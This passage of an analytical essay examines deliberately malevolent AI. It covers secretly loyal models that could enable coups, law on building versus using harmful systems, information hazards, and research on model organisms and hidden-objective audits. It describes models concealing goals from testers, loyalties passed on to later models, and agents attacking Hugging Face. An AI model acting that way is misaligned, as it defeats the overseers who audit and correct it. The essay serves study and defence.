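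The remedies differ as well. Against malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies check who their customers are, offer dangerous capabilities only through controlled online services, and watch for unusual behaviour. They also want developers to be legally liable for the damage their systems cause. Their suggestions for rogue AIs include an off-switch that several countries could operate together, and legal liability for cloud companies that host a dangerous agent. A cult with its own copy of a model never goes through the customer checks, but the off-switch and the cloud companies could still stop its agent. Someone who thinks of the cult purely as a misuser will prepare measures that it can avoid, and may forget the off-switch and the cloud companies.

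Hendrycks and colleagues add one measure that would hinder someone making a malevolent AI, which is control over the supply of computing hardware. It would hinder a cult that has to train a model from scratch more than one that has stolen or downloaded a finished model.

How much the distinction between malevolence and misuse matters depends on how well AI systems can survive by themselves. ChaosGPT could not plan far ahead, hack computers or copy itself, so its owner could stop it by closing a window. For systems like that, the term "misuse" leaves out almost nothing important. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far more capable, but they ran on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI could shut them down. Nobody has publicly documented a malevolent AI that outlived its maker's control. The older category is mostly about a danger that hasn't arrived, which partly explains why people who deal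 with frauds and deepfakes don't feel a need for it.

### An AI with a hidden master

A different case tests the two categories without requiring anyone to lose control. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, because coups have always needed the cooperation of many people and AI could replace them. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can resign or talk to journalists. The paper describes three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

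- **Open loyalty:** a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people, for example the leaders of an AI company, have the use of far better systems than anyone else, and employ them to plan and carry out the takeover.
- **Secret loyalty:** somebody builds AI systems that appear to serve their customers or the public but in fact serve him.

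Exclusive access is plainly misuse, since the conspirators could use an ordinary but very capable system. Open loyalty may also be misuse of an ordinary system, or it may require special training if the standard system would refuse to help with a coup. A secret loyalty requires a maker to build it into the system.

A senior person at an AI company, or a spy on its staff, might arrange extra training that teaches a model to behave normally in nearly all circumstances, favour its hidden master when that is safe, and conceal this from testers. The company would then sell the model to ministries, banks and eventually the army. If the company also used the model to help build its next one, the model could pass the loyalty on, so one act of sabotage could affect every later generation. Once enough of the state depended on these systems, the master would give them his instructions.

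By the definition used here, this is a deliberately malevolent AI, provided that the master means to coerce people, and a coup coerces nearly everyone. It belongs in cell a. It also meets Brundage and colleagues' later, looser definition, because somebody deploys AI to undermine the security of others. It fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition only awkwardly, because the people who use the system day to day are civil servants and officers who do nothing unethical with it and are among its victims.

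Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations that want to entrench their power, and they warn that controls against the first could assist the second. A secret loyalty in an AI could be either kind, since a chief executive and a junior engineer might both be able to plant one. Under *The AI Risk Repository*'s scheme, it would presumably count as human and intentional. Its timing would probably have to be "other", because the sabotage happens before deployment and any resulting coup happens after it.

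A company that looked for misuse in the usual way, by searching its customers' requests for signs of crime, would find nothing because the requests would be innocent. Davidson and his co-authors instead treat the maker as a suspect, as Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted. They recommend that companies have their models audited for hidden loyalties and secure the development process so that no insider can alter a model unnoticed.

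The case is also hard to distinguish from misalignment. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the danger of rogue AI with a story about a model that "plays along" with its company's safety tests while keeping a different goal, which it reveals only once people depend on it. A secretly loyal model would look much the same to a tester. But the goal in the story arises by accident in training, whereas a secret loyalty has a beneficiary, who can tell the system what the tests will be and may be in a position to cancel them. An investigator who called such a model misaligned would look for a fault in the training and might never look for the beneficiary.

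Nobody has shown publicly that a secret loyalty of this breadth is possible. The models Anthropic trained to respond to a hidden cue had a single narrow habit. A loyal model would have to recognise its master's interests in situations he never foresaw, and its loyalty would have to stay secret through years of further training by people who know nothing about it. Its master would therefore need to solve a good part of the alignment problem first.

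### Making and using in law

In 2015 Yampolskiy wrote that "very little could be done" to prevent malevolent AI until governments recognised its purposeful creation as a crime. Criminal law often treats the maker of a harmful thing separately from its user, and sometimes covers the maker much later than the user. In 1925 governments agreed not to use germ weapons in war, but they did not agree to stop developing and stockpiling them until 1972.

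Yampolskiy somewhat overstated the gap. No country had an offence of making malevolent AI as such, but many already punished people who write malware. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, despite its title, covers anyone who makes or adapts a program intending it to be used for a hacking offence. Parliament added that provision in 2006, and in the same year made it a crime to prepare for an act of terrorism, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. In 2015, a member of a British cult who trained an AI system to kill people for the cult's cause could therefore have gone to prison before the system hurt anyone.

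The nearest thing so far to a law against building malevolent AI concerns child sexual abuse images. Making an indecent image of a child was already illegal in Britain, with or without AI, but someone could train a model to produce such images and pass it on without making an image himself. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Ministers said that Britain would be the first country to have such a law.

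The offence's wording closely follows the distinctions in this debate. "Making" covers purpose-built systems and "adapting" covers repurposed ones. A general image model that a criminal could abuse falls outside the offence because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can produce such images, because honest developers feared prosecution if they tried. The proposal would solve the problem of the harmful model in a sealed laboratory by licensing testers, without judging each researcher's motives.

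The European Union's AI Act applies at a later stage. It bans certain practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them serious harm, and from 2 December 2026 the bans extend to AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The Act forbids companies and others to put a prohibited system on the market, put it into service or use it. It generally exempts research and development before that point, so it covers sellers and users but not someone who has only built a system. The penalties are fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, which might well deter a corporation but are unlikely to deter a cult. In the edition of the incident tracker quoted above, the MIT AI Risk Repository judged that 3% of reported incidents involved a practice that the Act prohibits.

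Hendrycks and colleagues would go further with civil liability. They argue that the company that develops a general-purpose system is often best placed to prevent harm from it, and they discuss strict liability, under which the company would pay for harm even if it had not been careless. This makes developers responsible for the malice of users and gives honest companies a reason to build safeguards. It would have no effect on a developer who intends the harm and has no money.

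Armies are even harder to regulate, because the states that would write the rules are also developing the weapons. The AI Act exempts systems built exclusively for military purposes. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks and three voted against. A group of experts in Geneva has been drafting possible terms to present to a review conference in 2026.

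Many delegations favour a two-part treaty that would ban weapons that could never comply with the laws of war, such as those whose targets nobody can predict or control, and restrict the rest. The diplomats have mostly bypassed Yampolskiy's question of where a better weapon ends and a malevolent AI begins. They ask whether a commander can control the weapon and distinguish soldiers from civilians when using it, regardless of whether its builders were malicious.

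That approach would not help with a secret loyalty, where the maker's intention is decisive. An engineer who planted one against his employer's wishes would probably break laws on computer misuse or fraud. A chief executive who ordered one for his own company's model, however, would be altering a product that the company owns. Prosecutors could charge him with conspiracy if they could prove that he planned a coup, but he might only want the option of one. An offence modelled on the British one could cover him if it punished anyone who builds a concealed loyalty into a system that others will rely on, even before the loyalty is used. The prosecution would still have to find the loyalty in the model, and no reliable method for that exists.

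## Whether the subject was neglected and whether to publish on it

Investigators are unlikely to get better at finding hidden loyalties unless somebody studies how to plant them. In 2016 Pistono and Yampolskiy thought almost nobody was doing this kind of research. They wrote that hundreds of papers had been published on building a safe machine but "nothing, to our knowledge" on designing a malevolent one. That June, Yampolskiy wrote in The Conversation that about 100 of the world's roughly 10,000 AI researchers worked entirely on how general-purpose systems might fail. Only a dozen or so of those 100 had formal training in the relevant sciences, and very few researchers studied malevolent AI.

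### Evil machines before 2016

In their abstract and introduction, Pistono and Yampolskiy say only that they know of no work on designing a malevolent machine. In the conclusion they claim more broadly that intentional malice in design "has not been addressed in scientific literature". Their bibliography contradicts this, because it includes Yampolskiy's 2015 paper, whose main argument is about intentional malice.

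In that paper, Yampolskiy writes of malevolent design that results in "artificial evil AI", citing Floridi and Sanders (2001), *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*. Philosophers traditionally distinguish moral evil, such as torture, from natural evil, such as an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders thought that some computer programs fitted neither category. Pollution is artificial, but it doesn't act by itself, so they blame the people who cause it. A software virus or a robot has some control over its actions, and they argue that it can do evil for which no human is directly responsible, much as parents aren't usually responsible for what their children do.

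This is nearly the opposite of Yampolskiy's subject, since he worried about machines whose evil comes directly from their makers. Floridi and Sanders mention that the creators of such programs are "possibly malevolent", but don't pursue the point. Their comparison with parents also fails for a malicious maker, because a father who trains his son to steal shares the blame for the thefts.

Yampolskiy also cites Özkural's *Godseed* (2014) as a survey of goals that might make an AI system behave malevolently. Özkural considered goals such as maximising intelligence, surviving, and accumulating control or capital, and found that even benevolent-looking ones could be risky. He was trying to design systems without malevolent motives, but someone who wanted to build a malevolent system could choose goals from his paper.

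Özkural dismisses the fear of a badly programmed superintelligence as "AI eschatology", a long chain of unlikely assumptions. He says people should worry instead about those "who will use robots for their evil deeds", and cites drone strikes. He ranked human malice above programming mistakes a year before Yampolskiy did, though he is the sort of sceptic Yampolskiy calls an AI risk denier.

Alexey Turchin's 2015 post *A map AGI failures modes and levels* sorts disasters by whether they happen before the AI starts to improve itself, while it is escaping its makers' control, or after it has taken over the world. Most of the failures are accidents, though Pistono and Yampolskiy took from the map an AI whose goals include causing suffering. Turchin also describes a hopeful idea from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a system's goals will probably go bad before it is powerful enough to hide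 the problem, so people could notice it for a short time. Turchin doubts this because some goals are harmless on a small scale and catastrophic on a large one. Another reason to doubt it is that a malicious builder can hide the problem while his system is still too weak to do so.

None of these works explains how to build a malevolent machine, but Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, had already built a sort of miniature one. He first drew up a checklist for deciding whether a person is evil. Scientific American's *Are You Evil?* reports that he then worked with graduate students on a computer model of a purely sinister person. The character, called E, dates from 2005, according to Technoccult's *The world's first deliberately evil AI* (2008). E began as a program that answered questions according to Bringsjord's definition of evil, and the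 team later gave it the face of a young man with dark stubble.

Gizmodo's *A computer program that is pure evil* describes one simulation in which the character E gives a boy a gun, reasoning that the boy wanted one and E had one. Bringsjord needed a definition of evil in formal logic because computers at the time processed English poorly. A talk announcement from his RAIR Lab mentions a second character, Arnie, and says that both might really be evil if the definition was right.

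E is a weak counterexample because it couldn't hurt anybody. Bringsjord wanted evil characters for interactive stories, according to jilltxt's *Simulating evil*, a blog post whose author doubted that E could ever destroy the world. But Pistono and Yampolskiy did not restrict their claim to dangerous machines. They even cite a 2010 dissertation by Micah Clark, from Bringsjord's university, on a machine that persuades people with fallacious arguments. The dissertation, subtitled "a blueprint for sophistic mendacity", comes close to being a published design for a malevolent program.

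The claim looks even weaker given the literature on malware and weapons. Mark Ludwig published a manual on writing computer viruses, with code, around 1990. In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed how an attacker could corrupt a learning system by adding bad examples to its training data, one of the methods in Yampolskiy's own matrix. Engineers had also been publishing work on military robots for decades, and Yampolskiy can hardly exclude these, since he considers them the main type of purposely dangerous AI.

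Pistono and Yampolskiy may have missed some of this because of a problem they themselves complain about. People who study dangerous AI work under many labels, including machine ethics, Friendly AI and software verification, and so don't share what they know. Bringsjord's work on E came from cognitive science and storytelling, where a safety researcher wouldn't think to look.

Whether the claim was true therefore depends on what it covers:

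| Supposedly unpublished | In 2016 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything on intentional malice in AI design | False: Yampolskiy had done it in 2015 | False |
| How to build software or robots that do harm | False: virus manuals, data poisoning, military robotics | False |
| How to give a program an evil character | False: E | False |
| How to make a capable general-purpose model harmful | Apparently true: no such models existed | False: researchers publish methods and sometimes data |
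| How to build a malevolent superintelligence | Apparently true | Apparently still true: nobody knows how to build any superintelligence |

Pistono and Yampolskiy probably meant the last row, or the last two. If so, they were right, but the gap was less surprising than they made it sound, because nobody had published a working design for a benevolent superintelligence either. The hundreds of papers on safe machines were proposals and arguments. In 2016 there was no comparable body of argument about malicious builders, and their paper helped to start one.

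By 2026 the wider subject was no longer neglected. Writers on AI risk describe intentional harms as often as unintentional ones, although few of the intentional harms they list are caused by people acting before a system is released. Anyone who wants to see how a harmful model comes about can download the training examples that Betley and colleagues used to produce emergent misalignment. The makers of malevolent AI still get less attention than its users, but far more than they used to.

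### Whether publishing attacks helps the defence

Pistono and Yampolskiy justify their paper by analogy with computer security, where they say the open exchange of attacks and defences has produced a "well-balanced cyber-ecosystem". In The Conversation, Yampolskiy also compares himself to a medical researcher who studies how a disease spreads to fight it.

A security researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives companies 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. The deadline puts pressure on companies that would rather ignore the problem, and publication then lets other people learn from it. The system needs both the private stage and the public one. MIT Technology Review's article on the 2016 paper, *How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*, describes only the first, in which experts spread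 the information "within their community but not beyond", while Pistono and Yampolskiy describe only the second.

Even then, a repair may come too late. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an attack, developed by the US National Security Agency, that exploited the flaw. On 12 May the WannaCry worm used that attack to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Many defenders had not installed the free patch, though it had been available for 59 days.

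Some attacks can't be patched because they don't depend on a mistake in anyone's software. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described how a virus could encrypt a victim's files so that only the attacker could unlock them, and then demand payment. The attack uses encryption that works as it should. They published it as a warning and discussed countermeasures, but criminals turned the method into a large business from about 2013, so seventeen years of warning did surprisingly little good. The paper probably also did little harm, because the criminals may well have thought of the method themselves.

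A recipe for a malevolent AI would resemble Young and Yung's virus more than the Windows flaw, since a malicious builder won't install a repair. Publication can still help protect the builder's targets. If honest developers know that a certain kind of training data makes models hostile, they can screen for it, and testers can learn to recognise such a model by its behaviour. But the recipe can be used the day it is published, while these defences take time to build.

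The analogy does hold for faults in particular AI products. Someone who finds a prompt that makes a commercial chatbot ignore its restrictions can tell the company, which can retrain the chatbot or block the prompt. The company has good reason to do so, and its customers get the fix without installing anything. But Pistono and Yampolskiy were writing about deliberately building a malevolent system, not about misusing one built for legitimate purposes.

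### Information hazards and the rules of 2016

Bostrom classified the dangers of true information by what spreads, in the 2011 paper from which Pistono and Yampolskiy took their definition of an artificial intelligence hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that somebody could act on without the details. An attention hazard can exist even when the facts are already public, because pointing to them saves a wrongdoer from having to work out which ones matter.

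The standard example of an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. The people who gave those warnings presumably wanted to make an attack less likely.

Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper carries almost no data hazard because of the details they left out. Their rule is looser than it first appears, though, because they withheld a detail only if it was useful to a wrongdoer, not obvious, and not quickly fixable. The rule would allow them to publish an obvious method with no remedy, or a new and useful one that defenders could fix quickly. WannaCry showed that defenders may not apply a fix even when they could do so quickly.

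Pistono and Yampolskiy end the paper by challenging other safety researchers to find specific problems that could lead to a malevolent AI. They ask these researchers to publish "concrete solutions" before the "problematic source code". This is sensible for a flaw that has a solution, and close to what security researchers already do. If a problem has no solution, the rule implies that researchers should say nothing about it, perhaps for ever. That also makes a solution harder to find, since outsiders can't work on a problem they haven't heard of. Security researchers deal with this by telling the software's maker in confidence, but Pistono and Yampolskiy name nobody who could receive a confidential report about malevolent AI.

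Their rules also leave each researcher to judge what is safe to publish. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten researchers independently discover the same dangerous method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Consulting one another first would help, but researchers who have kept their discoveries secret may not know whom to consult.

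### What the advice amounted to

Pistono and Yampolskiy's basic method is to reverse the safety measures that other people have recommended. Their general principles are to put the system on the internet without testing it, give it unlimited personal data, set it goals without checking for side effects, and let it run power plants, markets or nuclear weapons. They then discuss at length two further conditions, secret code and a lack of expert oversight.

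Most of this describes a careless builder. Reversing a safety rule usually produces negligence, but a malicious person has reasons to follow many of the rules. He would want to test his system, because an untested weapon might fail or harm him. He would also think hard about side effects if he hoped to survive them. Pistono and Yampolskiy partly admit this when they attribute the general principles to "ill-informed" designers and call missing oversight and secrecy "design mistakes", since a cult hiding from the police would keep its work secret on purpose.

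The list therefore no longer works well for identifying malicious developers. Respectable companies now connect their models to the internet, let them read customers' email and keep their best code secret. Few of them skip testing altogether, but anyone who applied the rest of the list would have to suspect most of the industry. The list is more useful as a description of what makes any dangerous system worse, whatever its maker intended.

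The paper is thus almost harmless to publish, but for the same reason it is less useful to defenders than the analogy with security research would suggest. A security paper lets its readers reproduce an attack and test a defence against it, but nobody could do either with the advice to avoid oversight.

### How the press took it

Reporters liked the paper's title. MIT Technology Review covered the paper within weeks of its release, concentrating on the conditions in which a malevolent AI might emerge. The article's author thought the conclusions would be uncomfortable reading "for one or two companies", since large firms were developing AI in private. On 20 May, SiliconANGLE's *New research paper explains how to create a malevolent AI* (2016) compared such a system to a computer virus on steroids. It noted that there were no known cases and presented the paper as a set of warning signs for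 the security industry.

Popular Science's *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do* compared the work to a project in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked people to invent weapons in their backyards so that it could find threats early. The article concluded that nothing on the list of harms was worse than what people had already done or threatened to do, so we had nothing to fear from machines that we shouldn't already fear from ourselves. That is fair for coups and propaganda, but it dismisses extinction much too quickly. People have threatened extinction but never carried it out, and a machine might succeed where they have failed.

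The most misleading headline appeared on Yampolskiy's own article of 13 June, which the World Economic Forum reprinted as *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*. He had written only that he and Pistono had explored how someone could construct one. Someone who saw just the headline would have thought that such a machine was possible and that scientists were working on it, and would have seen none of the warnings. If the paper created an information hazard, it was probably an attention hazard, and the headlines did more than the text to spread it.

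### Harmful models for study

That headline would be roughly accurate today. Safety researchers now train models to deceive, sabotage or pursue bad goals in order to study the results. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed calling such models "model organisms of misalignment". In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly or the mouse, that scientists study to learn about others. Just as researchers can give mice cancer to test a treatment, they can train a small model to deceive to test a remedy for deceptive AI.

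In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which bears directly on secret loyalties. They tested whether investigators could discover a goal hidden in a model. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which answers human raters would prefer and sometimes gets it wrong. Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents that described 52 errors reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and conceal its objective.

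The model also exploited errors it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general objective of getting high marks from reward models, not just a collection of habits. Four teams who didn't know any of this then investigated it. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and didn't find it.

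In a follow-up, researchers who knew the model's hidden objective tested eight techniques for exposing it. In one, they had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The text revealed the objective, apparently because the model had learned to hide it only when writing as the assistant.

These results are encouraging for a company that audits its own model, but much less so for a ministry that buys one. Finding a real saboteur's hidden aim would probably also be harder. The training data contained documents that spelled out the scheme, which a careful saboteur would delete, and a model that puts chocolate in unsuitable dishes reveals its aim far more often than one that waits for a coup. The experiment still gives defenders something to practise on, which Pistono and Yampolskiy hoped for but couldn't provide themselves. A saboteur could also learn from it which traces to remove.

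### The comparison with dangerous pathogens

People who distrust such experiments compare them to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know which mutations to watch for in wild birds. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and the journals published both papers in full in 2012. From 2014 to 2017 the US government paused funding for much research of this kind.

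Critics of the flu work objected mainly to the danger of an accident. In 2014, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 1-in-10,000 to 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the possible death toll to get 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier argued that the risk was vastly smaller.

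Most model organisms of misalignment, unlike the altered flu, have no new ability. Marks and colleagues, for example, only gave an existing model a new aim. A thief who stole it would get an assistant that flatters reward models, which is less useful to him than a normal one. Many other model organisms are small and far less capable than the systems anyone can already use. A model also can't infect people nearby.

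These differences shrink as the models improve. A hostile disposition matters more in a system that can hack, and researchers have good reasons to study capable systems, because results from weak ones may not carry over to them. For a test, OpenAI had weakened the safeguards on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it believed they could not get out. Those agents were not model organisms, because nobody had trained them to be hostile for study. A laboratory that deliberately trained an equally capable system to be malevolent would rely on the same sort of containment to hold a more dangerous system.

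The case for the research is therefore strong for weak models and depends on containment for powerful ones. The flu dispute also suggests that it is best to settle the rules before the experiment, because by the time the board considered the H5N1 papers, the viruses already existed and many scientists had heard how the teams made them.

### The charge against safety researchers

Model organisms bring to mind the last entry on the 2016 list, unethical safety researchers who build dangerous AI to justify their funding. There is still no public evidence that anyone has done this. Marks and colleagues, like other researchers who build model organisms, say openly that they trained the models to behave badly. Someone trying to frighten a funder would do better to hide the training and claim the model developed the behaviour by itself.

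The motive isn't absurd, though. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The US Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. It suggested that he acted partly because he feared for the future of his vaccine programme, which the attacks revived. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

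A milder version of the charge has better support. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. They criticized the research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and coming from a small, close-knit community that already believed in the danger. They didn't accuse anybody of fraud, and thought most of these researchers were sincerely worried. But sincere researchers can still design experiments that produce the alarming results they expect. These incentives apply to Yampolskiy too. He acknowledges funding from Elon Musk, who had warned publicly about AI, and from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject.

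If researchers publish the prompts, the training data and preferably the model, outsiders can check for both fraud and wishful thinking. They can see how much of the bad behaviour the researchers put there themselves and whether it appears without their help. But a malevolent builder would need the same materials to copy the result. Researchers should publish everything for a model that sneaks chocolate into recipes. If a capable model persistently tried to do harm, they would probably have to show the evidence to a few trusted reviewers and ask everyone else to rely on the reviewers' judgement.
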